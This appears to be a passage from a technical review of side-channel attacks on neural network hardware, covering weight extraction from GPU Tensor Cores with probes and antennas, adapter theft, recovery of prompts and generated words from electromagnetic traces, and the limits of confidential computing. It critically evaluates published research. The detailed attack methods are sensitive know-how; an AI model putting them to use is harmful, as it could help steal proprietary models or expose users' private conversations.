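The researchers could not recover the biases on the Orin Nano because the program stores them as 32-bit floating-point numbers, even when the weights have only 8 bits. They lacked the computing power to test all 2³² values. Fillo and colleagues have since shown that an attacker may not have to test them all. They recovered a 32-bit weight exactly by first finding its approximate value and then testing nearby numbers. After preparing with 50,000 traces from known weights, they succeeded in 99% of attempts with 171 traces. But they attacked a single weight on a microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz, and used the same board for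 the preparation and the attack. Nobody has shown that this search works on a GPU's biases.

Deeper layers with 8-bit weights are the largest gap. They have more than four input channels, so each partial sum gains four weights at a time. The attacker can no longer simply set three inputs to zero, because the inputs come from the previous layer.

Horvath and colleagues propose two ways around this. The first is to record traces for many random inputs and keep only those in which the right three values happen to be zero. ReLU makes such traces more common because it outputs many zeros. If half of the values were zero, independently of one another, one trace in sixteen would have zeros in the three right places and a usable value in the fourth. Collecting 300,000 such traces would take 4.8 million recordings for one of the four positions. The second is to solve equations for an image that makes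 the previous layer output the required zeros. This would need fewer traces, but the equations become harder to satisfy as more layers lie between the image and the target. The researchers did not recover any deeper 8-bit weights with either method.

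## Extracting weights from Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* targeted programs that used a GPU's CUDA cores, but larger networks do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores. According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), virtually all modern deep learning relies on Tensor Cores for most of its arithmetic, while CUDA cores handle jobs such as activation functions. In *Kraken* (SaTML 2026), Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from Tensor Cores using a probe close to the chip. They also used an antenna up to a metre away to look for signs of a language model's weights.

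### Many products in one instruction

A Tensor Core instruction computes

D = A · B + C

where A is a matrix of inputs, B a matrix of weights and C the running totals from earlier instructions. All 32 threads of a warp take part, supplying the numbers from their registers and receiving the results there. In *Kraken*'s test network, A had 16 rows and B had eight columns, so one instruction produced 16 × 8 = 128 results, or four per thread. Each row of A held the inputs from a different position in the image, and each column of B held weights from a different kernel.

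A single Tensor Core result can be the sum of 16 products. An attacker who sees only the final sum would have to guess 16 8-bit weights together, or 128 bits in total. An AES key can be just as long, but AES has a structure that lets an attacker recover the key byte by byte, and the sum does not. In this program, each instruction loaded only four weights from each kernel, which reduces the search to 32 bits, the same size as in *BarraCUDA*'s attack on the Orin Nano's CUDA cores.

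The search would be much smaller if the Tensor Core added the products one at a time and each partial sum leaked. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't specify the order of addition (*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, 2025). In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), Khattak and Mikaitis inferred the arithmetic by giving GPUs carefully chosen numbers and refining a software model until its outputs matched the hardware's bit for bit. For 16-bit floating-point numbers, the A100 and two GPUs of the same generation as the RTX 4090 add eight products and the running total in one step and round only once. The H100 and B200 add sixteen products at a time.

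The products within such a step therefore have no order, and a running total exists only between steps. Each product depends on only one weight and must still appear somewhere inside the Tensor Core. However, a model that reproduces the outputs does not show when a product appears or which bits it flips. Horvath and colleagues left attacks on the inside of the Tensor Core to future work and targeted the ordinary registers that receive its results.

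There is good evidence that the numbers in a matrix multiplication affect a GPU's power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites measurements of an A100 that drew 67% more power on average with random matrix values than with fixed ones. But that experiment changed all the values at once, and an attack on weights has to detect the effect of changing one.

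### Adding up a warp's bit flips

*BarraCUDA* predicted the bit flips in a single thread and treated everything else as noise. But a Tensor Core instruction multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs, so 16 of the 128 results depend on the same weight. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict all 16. The warp-level leakage model adds up these predictions:

P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

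Here HD is the Hamming distance, sᵢ is the running total for the i-th row of inputs before the instruction, and sᵢ′ is the total after it. The attacker calculates P for every possible value of the weight and compares the predictions with the traces as before. The other 112 results count as noise.

In the earlier example, each running total was 12 and the inputs were 5, 1 and 2. A weight of 3 flipped 4, 2 and 4 bits, and a weight of 4 flipped 3, 3 and 2. If the GPU makes all three updates at once, the model predicts 10 flips for a weight of 3 and 8 for a weight of 4. The probe picks up the three updates together, so the predicted sum fits the signal better than the prediction for a single update.

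If the 16 results contribute equally and independently, predicting their sum gives a correlation ρ that is √16 = 4 times as strong as predicting one result. The number of traces an attack needs is roughly proportional to 1/ρ², so it should fall by a factor of about 16. The gain is smaller if the inputs resemble one another or the threads write their results at slightly different times.

### Using the same weight again

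A GPU uses each weight of a kernel many times during one inference. The warp-level model covers the uses that happen at the same moment. Horvath and colleagues also combined different moments in the same trace, which they call a higher-order attack. For two moments, they add the predictions and combine the measurements t₁ and t₂ into one number:

P_comb = P₁ + P₂

t_comb = (t₁ + t₂)²

They then calculate the correlation between P_comb and t_comb. The method works the same way for three or more moments. It is not specific to GPUs, because other hardware also reuses weights.

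The name comes from attacks on encryption devices that use masking, a defence that splits each secret value into random parts. The attacker has to combine measurements from several moments, because a single moment reveals nothing about the secret. In *Kraken*, each moment leaks information about the weight by itself, and combining several reduces the number of traces needed.

Horvath and colleagues squared the sum because this worked best in their experiments. If the sum in one trace is m + d, where m is the average over all traces and d is that trace's deviation from it, the square is m² + 2md + d². When m is much larger than d, the square changes almost in proportion to d, so squaring preserves the information. When m is close to zero, the square is almost d², which is the same for upward and downward deviations of equal size, so the correlation disappears.

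### Weights from a small network

Horvath and colleagues tested both methods on a Jetson Orin Nano. Removing the heatsink exposes the GPU's silicon, which is transparent to infrared light, so they could photograph the structures inside the chip. The image showed the SMs and the four partitions in each, which contain the registers that receive the Tensor Core's results. They could then search a small area with the probe instead of the whole chip. Their oscilloscope took 20 billion samples per second, about 22 for each cycle of the 920 MHz clock.

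The target was a network of two convolutional layers with 32 kernels each and 8-bit integer weights. The first layer had nine weights per kernel, or 288 in total, and its program ran 16 warps on four SMs. Each of the four processed all the weights with different inputs, so one well-placed probe could in principle have been enough.

As in *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues set three of every four inputs to zero to recover one weight at a time. Without the zeros, an attacker would have to do the full 32-bit search and would probably need more traces. As a compromise, they suggest setting two inputs to zero and recovering two weights at a time, which requires searching 65,536 combinations.

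The paper reports extracting all 288 weights. Its plots show the attack only on the eighth weight of each of the first three kernels, so the paper's statement is the only evidence for the other weights. The experiments did not include an attack on the second layer, where an attacker cannot simply set the inputs to zero.

*Kraken* gives the average number of traces per weight with the warp-level model as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. *BarraCUDA* needed about 300,000 on average on the Orin Nano, so the new model needed either about as many traces or a third as many. The 300,000 may have been intended as *BarraCUDA*'s figure. Even at 300,000, *Kraken* would have needed about as many traces as *BarraCUDA* despite attacking a harder target, which had a faster clock and Tensor Cores that did more work in parallel.

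Neither figure measures the benefit of the warp-level model alone, because the probe, the processing and the type of GPU core also changed. Running the old and new models on the same traces would have been a better test.

Combining several of the moments at which the GPU used a weight helped further. In the best case that Horvath and colleagues plot, for one weight at a favourable probe position, combining three moments brought the correct value to rank 0 after just over 10,000 traces. They found that probe position was still the most important factor, and each position picked up only some of the moments.

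### What quantisation reveals beforehand

Networks usually have floating-point weights after training. Developers often convert them to small integers, which is known as quantisation. A common method divides the weights into blocks and scales each block so that its largest weight uses the full range:

q = round(w · (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1) / max|w|)

Here w is the original weight, q the integer and b the number of bits. (The paper's formula has 2ᵇ − 1, but this is too large for signed integers.) With 8 bits, the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 become 127, −51 and 25. The weight with the largest magnitude in each block always becomes 127 or −127, so an attacker who knows the method and the block size knows before measuring anything that each block contains one of these values.

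This leak is small, though Horvath and colleagues present it as a leak in its own right. The attacker doesn't know which weight has the extreme value. If all 255 values from −127 to 127 were equally likely, about 22% of blocks of 32 weights would contain 127 or −127 by chance, so learning that a block does contain one gives the attacker about two of the block's roughly 256 bits of information. The leak may be more useful for checking a result, since a recovered block without an extreme value must contain an error. To calculate the original weights, the attacker would also need the scale of each block, which can't be worked out from the integers.

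### An antenna in front of an RTX 4090

For their second set of experiments, Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090. They placed an antenna 25 cm from the GPU with the computer's glass cover removed, and then 100 cm away with glass in between. They did not modify the graphics card, whereas a near-field attack would require removing its heatsink, which could overheat or damage the GPU.

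Both antenna positions, 25 cm and 100 cm, are well beyond the far-field boundary of about 1 cm that Horvath and colleagues calculated for the chip, but they are not certain that the chip is the source. By the same formula, the 25 cm position would be in the near field if the radiating part were longer than about 12 cm, and the 100 cm position if it were longer than about 24 cm. Graphics cards of this class are over 30 cm long. The measurements still succeeded at both distances, but the signal may not weaken with distance as simply as it does in the far field, so the two positions are a poor basis for predicting what an antenna would receive from several metres away.

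They tuned the receiver to the GPU's core clock at 2,565 MHz. The memory clock's signal was much stronger, but they expected the core clock's signal to carry more detail about the numbers being processed. Under a heavier load, the monitoring software reported a core clock of 2,865 MHz, yet the signal at that frequency was negligible and the leakage remained at 2,565 MHz. They suspect the clock was switching between the two frequencies.

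The receiver took 4 million samples per second, so each sample covered about 640 clock cycles. Unlike the near-field probe, the receiver could not isolate a single instruction. An effect was visible only if it persisted or repeated over many cycles.

Horvath and colleagues targeted weights in W_q, W_k and W_v, three matrices by which each layer of Llama multiplies the numbers that represent a token. They first ran the fixed-versus-random test on single weights, with 300,000 traces per test, and found signs of leakage. Because the timing varied between traces, they aligned the traces at several points and merged the results. The test with a batch of 128 prompts used identical prompts, so the contributions of threads handling the same values would have added up. An attacker would not have this advantage on a server handling different users' prompts. The same setup also picked up leakage related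 to the inputs and showed the number of generated tokens.

They then tried correlation analysis. At 100 cm, they recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the traces for each input, which reduces independent noise by a factor of √500, or about 22. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. The correct value had rank 0 in W_q, rank 4 in W_k and rank 11 in W_v. At 25 cm without glass, 1 million traces gave better results.

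If the signal contained no information and all ranks were equally likely, a weight would reach rank 11 or better about once in 425 attempts. Three such results are strong evidence of leakage, unless the researchers picked them from a large number of attempts.

These results are much weaker evidence that an attacker could steal a weight. The leading guess was correct for only one of the three weights. The correct value was among the twelve best guesses for all three, but an attacker could not have known that twelve was enough without knowing the answers. Horvath and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that exploiting the leakage is not yet practical.

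### The seven weights that the attacker knew

The instruction that Llama used on the RTX 4090 adds eight products before writing the result to a register:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

An attacker who knows the first seven weights has to guess only the 16 bits of w₈, rather than all eight weights together, which would be 128 bits.

Horvath and colleagues propose a way to reduce this search. If the attacker could keep x₁ to x₇ the same in every trace and vary only x₈, the first seven products would add up to a constant u:

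s = w₈x₈ + u

The attacker would need to guess only the 32-bit value of u, not the seven weights. The weight itself adds about 12 bits, because the researchers consider only the 5,106 values they expect in Llama's first layer. These add up to the paper's estimate of 44 bits per weight. The value of u has 32 bits regardless of how many products it contains, so the estimate would be the same for the H100's sixteen products.

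According to the paper, these 5,106 values lie between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 in magnitude. That range contains 8,520 values in Llama's number format, or about 13 bits. A count of 5,106 fits a lower limit of 10⁻⁶. Using 8,520 would bring the total to about 45 bits, so the error hardly affects the argument.

Horvath and colleagues consider a 44-bit search feasible for an attacker with enough computing power. At *BarraCUDA*'s speed, one RTX 3080 would need more than 4,000 years to test 2⁴⁴ candidates. Averaging should make each guess much faster to test, since the analysis then compares only 4,000 values instead of millions. But even if the search ran a thousand times faster, it would still take more than four years per weight.

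The larger obstacle is that the attacker cannot choose the inputs freely. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. Changing the token from "dog" to "cat" replaces the whole list. To vary x₈ alone, the attacker would need many tokens whose embeddings agree exactly in seven neighbouring numbers and differ in the eighth.

Setting inputs to zero, as on the Jetson, fails for the same reason. Horvath and colleagues mention using a laser to disturb the chip and force part of the sum to a constant value, but this requires close physical access and they doubt that it is practical. Otherwise, the attacker would have to measure the individual products inside the Tensor Core. An attacker would have to manage one of these difficult steps before starting the search estimated at 44 bits.

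### Errors that build up

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Kraken*, studies how mistakes in recovered weights affect an attack that uses each weight to find the next. The researchers simulated the traces so they could control the noise and attack complete networks.

The simulation used a noise level that reproduced *BarraCUDA*'s results. With random weights, and with the correct earlier values supplied at every step, the simulated attack recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0 and 76% in the second. When the attack instead targeted a trained network and had to rely on its own earlier guesses, with the same noise and 12.24 million traces, it recovered only 34% of the first layer's weights exactly and less than 2% of the second layer's.

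Even without noise, the simulation often gave the correct weight and its nearest neighbour the same sum, because it rounded its running totals to 16 bits. This happened for about half of all inputs at the second weight of a kernel and for nearly all inputs late in a long kernel. Llama's Tensor Core instructions multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in a 32-bit format, which can hold the product of a 16-bit weight and input exactly. Rounding should therefore hide far fewer of Llama's weights. It does not affect the integer sums on the Jetson.

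An attacker may not need the exact weights to make a working copy of a network. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 traces were enough to copy an eight-layer network and match its accuracy, although even 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight exactly. Deeper networks were harder to copy. One with 11 layers needed 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were not enough for one with 21. The simulation did not include a language model, but it suggests that recovering single weights in the first layer is weak evidence that an attacker could recover the rest of a network.

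### Stealing only the fine-tuning

Horvath and colleagues argue that a thief may be able to avoid extracting a complete model. Many developers start from a public language model and adapt it to their own purposes, often with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original weights stay fixed, and training adds a small set of new ones. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the calculation for one layer as

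h = Wx + αBAx

where x is the input, W the original weight matrix, α a scaling factor, and A and B the new matrices, together known as an adapter. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so the adapter adds only 2 × 8 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights. A thief who can download W needs only these, less than 1% as many.

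This greatly reduces the number of weights to extract, but each remains just as hard to recover. The antenna experiment in *Kraken* targeted weights in Llama's original matrices, which are public, and the paper reports no extraction of an adapter. The attack also assumed that the attacker knew seven neighbouring weights. A public base model does not provide these for an adapter, because the neighbours of an adapter weight are also secret adapter weights.

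The time needed depends heavily on that assumption. If the neighbours are known, each weight has 5,106 candidates, and one RTX 3080 at *BarraCUDA*'s speed could test them for all 32,768 weights in about 16 days. If each weight requires a 44-bit search, the same card would need thousands of years for the first weight. The actual time could fall between these figures or outside them, depending on what leaks from inside the Tensor Core.

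Developers can also add the adapter to the original matrix before using the model, so that the GPU multiplies by a single matrix, W + αBA. Almost every weight may then differ from the public version, but a thief would not have to extract them all, because the matrix of differences has low rank. If its rank is 8, eight of its rows and eight of its columns are generally enough to calculate the rest. However, the GPU stores the combined weights with limited precision, and rounding can hide part of a small change.

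Knowing the base model can also help a thief estimate the inputs to each layer. Adapters often cover many layers, and the thief has to know the inputs to each one. If the adapter makes only small changes, the public model approximates these inputs well, which may limit the build-up of errors that Qaiss and colleagues found. It is unknown how good the approximation has to be, because neither team simulated or attacked an adapter.

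Horvath and colleagues also apply the LoRA argument to near-field attacks, where the signal is much stronger. But their near-field result relied on setting inputs to zero, and a language model's embeddings prevent this.

An attacker can also copy an adapter without measuring the GPU. *StolenLoRA* (2025) sends computer-generated images to an adapted vision model and trains a copy on its answers. In *VeilTune* (2026), the attacker supplies the data for fine-tuning and fits a copy of the adapter to intermediate results that the training protocol reveals. These attacks confirm that adapters are worth protecting. However, someone who can send a model thousands of known prompts, 500 times each, may find it easier to learn from the model's answers than from signals recorded with an antenna.

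## Recovering inputs, prompts and generated text

The attacks on weights assumed that the attacker knew the inputs. An attacker can combine hundreds of thousands of traces to recover weights, because they stay the same from one run to the next. A user usually submits a photograph or prompt only once, so an attacker trying to recover it has only one trace. Researchers have still recovered inputs or generated words from microcontrollers, FPGAs and a Raspberry Pi's processor, but the evidence from GPUs is much weaker.

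### What an RTX 4090 gives away

Horvath and colleagues also tested whether the signal their antenna picked up from an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B depended on the model's inputs. They ran a fixed-versus-random test on the first layer, using 50,000 traces and a batch of 32 copies of the same input. The t values had large peaks throughout the trace.

The signal therefore depends on the inputs, but the test conditions made this dependence easy to detect. The researchers changed every number that represents the input, whereas two real prompts may differ in a single word. As in the tests on weights, the identical copies in the batch strengthened the signal. The test also used 50,000 traces, but a user's prompt may produce only one.

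The number of generated tokens was easier to see. Each token takes one pass through the model, and the passes were clearly visible in traces of answers of one to five tokens. The first pass always took longer than the rest. Horvath and colleagues attribute this partly to caching, but the first pass also processes the whole prompt, so its duration may hint at the prompt's length.

An attacker who learns the length of an answer can tell whether the model replied with one word or several paragraphs, but learns almost nothing about the wording. If answers can have up to 1,000 tokens, the exact length provides at most about 10 bits of information, while a single token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 can carry about 17 bits.

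Batch size also affected the signal. Larger batches took longer, though not in proportion to their size. An attacker who sees a long pass may not know whether a large batch or a long prompt caused it.

### An input from a single trace

One trace can be enough to recover an input because a network uses each input many times. In a dense layer, every neuron multiplies the same input by a different weight. Batina and colleagues cut a single trace into one piece per multiplication and treated the pieces as separate measurements. They then applied the same correlation analysis used to recover weights, but guessed the input and predicted its products with the known weights.

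Batina and colleagues attacked an 8-bit ATmega328P microcontroller and estimated unknown inputs to within 0.01 at best. The attack needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably. They concluded that it would work well on networks with 40 or more neurons in the first layer, which is small by modern standards. They presented the attack separately in a conference poster, *Recovering the input of neural networks via single shot side-channel attacks* (2019).

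The attacker must know the weights, which is realistic for a public network but otherwise requires stealing them first. The attacker must also be able to distinguish the individual multiplications in the trace, as is possible on a microcontroller.

### Recognising the kind of input

In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) present ScaAR, an attack that predicts the class of an image, such as "dog", instead of reconstructing it. They point out that someone spying on a patient may only want to know whether the patient has a certain disease. The attacker needs a profiling device but doesn't need to know the network's weights.

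Their overview of seven earlier attacks on inputs lists only CPUs and FPGAs as targets. Six of the seven used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The exception, *Leaky Nets* (2021), recovered inputs from microcontrollers using simple differences in power and timing.

Liu and colleagues tested ScaAR on an FPGA running at 100 MHz and on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 3B, which they slowed to 600 MHz to suit their oscilloscope. They held a near-field probe to each board and recorded one trace per image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used 9,000 traces to prepare the attack and 1,000 to test it. Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table compares ScaAR's accuracy with that of the network under attack, in percent.

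| Device | Network | Images | ScaAR | Network itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | ResNet-18 | MNIST | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| FPGA | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 89.4 | 94.1 |
| FPGA | SqueezeNet | Ten ImageNet classes | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| FPGA | Five dense layers | MNIST | 45.6 | 84.2 |
| Raspberry Pi 3B | LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 72.4 |

On the Raspberry Pi, ScaAR identified the true class far more often than the network did, which is surprising. This is possible in principle because the trace depends on the whole image, not just on the network's output. But a classifier can also score well by picking up something unrelated to the image. For example, if an experimenter records all the traces for one class before starting the next, the classifier can identify the class from slow drift in the equipment.

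Two further tests of a small network make this explanation less likely for the FPGA. ScaAR could not predict the class when the network was untrained, which suggests that it did not rely on drift or on the transfer of the image to the chip. Removing and remounting the probe lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 80.0%. The same tests on the Raspberry Pi would show whether its 96.3% accuracy is as reliable.

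An attacker also has to train the classifier on a network compiled the same way as the victim's. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, built four versions of one network for the same FPGA, using different circuits for storage and arithmetic. A classifier trained on one version was right only about 10 to 15% of the time on another, barely better than guessing.

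Researchers have also studied accelerators other than FPGAs. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an electromagnetic attack on inputs to Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks.

### Reading words from a Raspberry Pi

Liu and colleagues also ran a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5. As on the RTX 4090, they could determine the length of the answer. They could also use a t-test to distinguish two tokens, the "H" of "Happiness" and the "Sad" of "Sadness". Alhalawani and colleagues have since identified individual words on the same type of computer. They attacked Llama 3.2 1B, the model used in the antenna experiments on the RTX 4090, this time running on the CPU.

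Their target was the multiplication at the end of each pass,

z = Wh

where h is the hidden state, W is a public matrix with one row for each token, and z contains the tokens' scores. The CPU uses each number in h once per row, or 128,256 times in total. This is the same kind of repetition that made it possible to recover an input from a single trace on a microcontroller. The multiplication took 22.5 milliseconds, and the recording of it contained 11.25 million samples.

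Alhalawani and colleagues converted each recording into a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. They then trained an image-recognition network to identify the word from 50 possibilities, including "cancer" and "depression". The best network for spectrograms was right 97.2% of the time, whereas networks that worked directly on the samples were right at most 6.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 2% of the time.

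Training the network takes many traces, but a less accurate attack needs far fewer. Accuracy was 66% with 100 training traces per word and 89% with 250. Once trained, the network needs only one trace to identify a word.

Like the classifier that chose among 15 published architectures, this one always picks an answer from its list, even when the correct one is missing. It was often just as confident on medical words it had not been trained on. An attacker could therefore learn that the conversation is about medicine without learning the word.

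### Words outside the list

To cover the whole vocabulary, Alhalawani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the hidden state from the spectrogram. The attacker multiplies this estimate by W to get a score for every token, then guesses the token with the highest score. For the 50 words in the training data, the guess was correct 94.3% of the time.

That figure is weak evidence of performance on arbitrary text. In the main dataset, each word always came from the same prompt, so it always produced the same hidden state. The network had only 50 different states to learn and could score well without being able to estimate any others.

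The better test used 25 words that were missing from the training data. At first, the correct token had a median rank of 1,327, counting from 1. The researchers then made two changes:

- They subtracted the average hidden state from the training targets. Hidden states have much in common whatever the word, and removing the common part forced the network to learn the differences. The median rank improved to 443.
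- They trained the network to rank the correct token above the rest of the vocabulary, not just to match the states of the 50 words. The median rank improved to 54, and the correct token was among the first 100 in 67% of traces.

A random ranking would put the correct token in the first 100 only 0.08% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because a fixed list of medical terms would also beat chance on medical words. Comparing the attack with such a list would show how much of the 67% comes from the signal.

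The final version often ranked the correct token in the first 100 but almost never in the first five, which is odd. The network may have learned to give all 50 training words high scores regardless of the trace, an explanation that the figures fit but don't prove. An unseen word could then hardly rank better than 51st, and a median of 54 would be close to the best possible result. If so, removing the training words from the list would bring many correct tokens near the top.

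For now, an attacker who records an unfamiliar word gets a shortlist of candidates. Given the shortlists for several successive words, a language model might help to choose a word from each, since most combinations would make no sense. The experiment recovered single words and did not try this.

### How the prompts were scored

The hidden state contains information about the prompt as well as the next word, so Alhalawani and colleagues tried to recover the prompt from it. They ran about 2.7 million prompts through the public model and recorded the hidden state for each. They used most of these pairs to train a network to generate a prompt from a hidden state. This step required no measurements, because anyone can run the public model in software.

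They then gave this network the states they had estimated from traces. In a test on 1,024 prompts, the recovered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals. Cosine similarity compares two texts represented as lists of numbers, and is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The recovered prompt contained the correct keyword 88.7% of the time.

However, every test prompt was an instruction to say "hello" followed by a keyword, and nothing else. The keyword was the only part that changed, and it also appeared in the model's answer. An attacker who had already identified the generated word would have learned nothing new about the user from the recovered prompt.

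The similarity score is also hard to interpret, because prompts of this form resemble each other even when their keywords differ. For the keyword "sadness", the network produced a prompt with the right form but with "hello sleep" as the keyword. The keyword is the only secret in the prompt, so the share of correct keywords is the more useful result.

The researchers had excluded the exact wording of the test prompts from the network's training data, and the network expressed the same request in other words rather than simply repeating a memorised sentence. But the training data also included 136,000 prompts made by filling in generic templates, which may have prepared the network for similar requests. A stronger test would use ordinary questions that the answer does not repeat, such as one describing symptoms.

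### The conditions of the attack

Alhalawani and colleagues placed their probe on the underside of the board, directly below the processor. They fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz and recorded 120,750 traces for the main dataset, or 2,415 per word. The prompt ensured that the keyword was always the second token of the answer. A signal from a pin on the board marked the final multiplication, so they could cut every recording at the right place.

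An attacker would not have this signal, so the researchers suggest searching the recording for the repeating pattern of the passes instead. They also expect changes in clock speed and differences between recording sessions to cause difficulties. Their test traces came from the same collection as the training traces, so the reported accuracy does not reflect these effects.

Real conversations would also put words in many different contexts. To measure the effect of context, the researchers compared the hidden states for the same 50 words in 17 prompts. States for the same word in different prompts had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for different words in the same prompt. The word therefore affected the hidden state somewhat more than the prompt did, which is encouraging for an attacker. But the researchers took these exact states from the model, and estimates from traces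 would be less precise.

An attacker who can run software on the victim's computer or observe its network traffic may not need a probe. Researchers have inferred generated tokens from shared processor caches, and prompt topics from encrypted traffic. A physical attack is more useful against an offline device, which people may use because they want to keep their conversations private.

### What would change on a GPU

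Alhalawani and colleagues leave GPUs to future work and expect higher clock frequencies and parallel execution to make the attack harder. Parallel execution would interfere with the method of Batina and colleagues, because an attacker could no longer cut the trace into pieces that each contain one multiplication.

A trained classifier does not need such pieces, and parallel computation can even make it more accurate. The 2026 experiments on FPGAs included three versions of a network that divided the same computation into more or fewer steps. The attack identified the class of 50.2% of images on the most parallel version, which processed 3,144 images per second, and 26.6% on the least parallel, which processed 241 per second. All the circuits were working on the same image, so doing more at once probably strengthened the part of the signal that depended on that image.

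A server may batch prompts from many users, which would make any one prompt harder to recover. In the input test on the RTX 4090, all 32 inputs in the batch changed together. If only one had changed, the effect on the signal would have been roughly 1/32 as large, and reaching the same t value would have taken about 32², or roughly 1,000, times as many traces. The other users' prompts would also vary and add noise. An attacker who recovered a word would still have to work out whose conversation it came from.

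Someone who runs a language model on their own graphics card gets no such protection, since the card may handle only one prompt at a time. It is then difficult to record enough detail. The antenna receiver of Horvath and colleagues took 4 million samples per second. If the final multiplication took as long on the GPU as on the Raspberry Pi, the receiver would record 90,000 samples of it, less than 1% of what Alhalawani and colleagues had. A GPU would probably finish much sooner, so the receiver would record even fewer. A near-field probe could record more, but would require access to the card. Since both teams used Llama 3.2 1B, repeating the 50-word experiment on an RTX 4090 with one prompt at a time would directly test how well the attack works on a GPU.

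## Why encrypted transfer does not cover these attacks

Many companies run their models on someone else's servers, and a server's operator can normally read whatever is in its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. NVIDIA first offered it on the H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, and has kept it in the Blackwell and Rubin generations. The technology encrypts weights and prompts while they travel to the GPU. The GPU then decrypts them to do its calculations, and the attacks in the earlier sections measured signals from those calculations.

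In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, 18% reported using some form of confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it (cited in Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026).

### A weight's path to the GPU

A developer can keep a model encrypted until attestation proves that the server is safe to use. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the server sends signed evidence of its hardware and software, and a verification service compares it with approved values. If everything matches, the server receives the key that decrypts the weights.

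The weights then enter a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the CPU isolates from the operator's software. The CPU encrypts everything it writes to this virtual machine's memory, using a key that the operator's software never has.

The GPU cannot read this memory either, so the weights reach it through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the operator can read. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) describes this process for the H100. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine and shares a secret session key with the GPU. It encrypts the weights with this key and places them in the buffer. The GPU copies the encrypted weights from there over PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU, and decrypts them as it writes them to its own memory.

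Researchers have reconstructed networks by recording unencrypted traffic on PCIe and memory connections. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, expect encryption to make this older attack harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the link uses AES encryption with 256-bit keys and a counter that changes with every message. The same weights therefore look different each time they cross the link. An eavesdropper can still see how much data crosses it and when.

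The weights are decrypted when they reach the GPU because, as Gu and colleagues point out, code and data have to be unencrypted in the GPU's memory for the GPU to work on them. The H100 protects this memory with hardware firewalls instead of encryption. The firewalls stop the CPU and other GPUs from reading a protected region, which takes up most of the memory, and they stop the SMs from writing outside it. An SM loads a weight from that region into a register, multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a partial sum, as it would on an unprotected GPU. The GPU encrypts data again only when it sends results out.

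The table shows where the earlier attacks found their signals along this path.

| Where the weights are | Form | Signal that earlier attacks measured |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | None |
| PCIe link | Encrypted | None |
| GPU memory | Plain, behind firewalls | Radiation that followed memory use and revealed layers |
| Registers and arithmetic units | Plain | Bit flips in partial sums, which revealed weights |

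The supply current, which revealed layers and the kind of work, combines the activity of all the GPU's parts.

The attacks on layers and weights targeted Jetson boards and consumer graphics cards without confidential computing. The way confidential mode works suggests that the same signals would appear on an H100 with the mode on. A simple test would be to repeat the coil measurements on the H200 NVL, also a Hopper GPU, with the mode on and then off.

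Traces recorded in confidential mode would probably differ slightly from those recorded in normal mode. NVIDIA reports that models run at up to 98% of their normal speed in confidential mode, and that much of the slowdown during inference comes from the extra time needed to start each piece of work. An attacker might therefore have to train a classifier on a profiling device in the same mode, but a short delay between two layers would not hide either layer.

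### Calculating with encrypted numbers

The GPU cannot simply leave the weights encrypted while it multiplies them. On the PCIe link, AES encrypts a number by flipping some of its bits, and the key determines which ones. Suppose the weight is 3, or 0011 in binary, and the key flips the 4s bit and the 1s bit. The encrypted weight is then 0110, or 6. Multiplying it by an input of 7 gives 42, or 101010. Decrypting that product by flipping the same two bits gives 101111, or 47, but the correct product is 21.

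The GPU therefore has to decrypt the weight first, and from then on its registers behave as they would without encryption. In the earlier example, a weight of 3 and an input of 5 flipped four bits of a partial sum, and those same bits flip whether or not the weight was encrypted on its way to the GPU.

Some forms of encryption allow calculation on data without decrypting it. The best known is fully homomorphic encryption, but Forough and colleagues put its overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. At that overhead, an answer that normally takes one second would take between 100 seconds and almost three hours. They consider it impractical for interactive models with billions of parameters.

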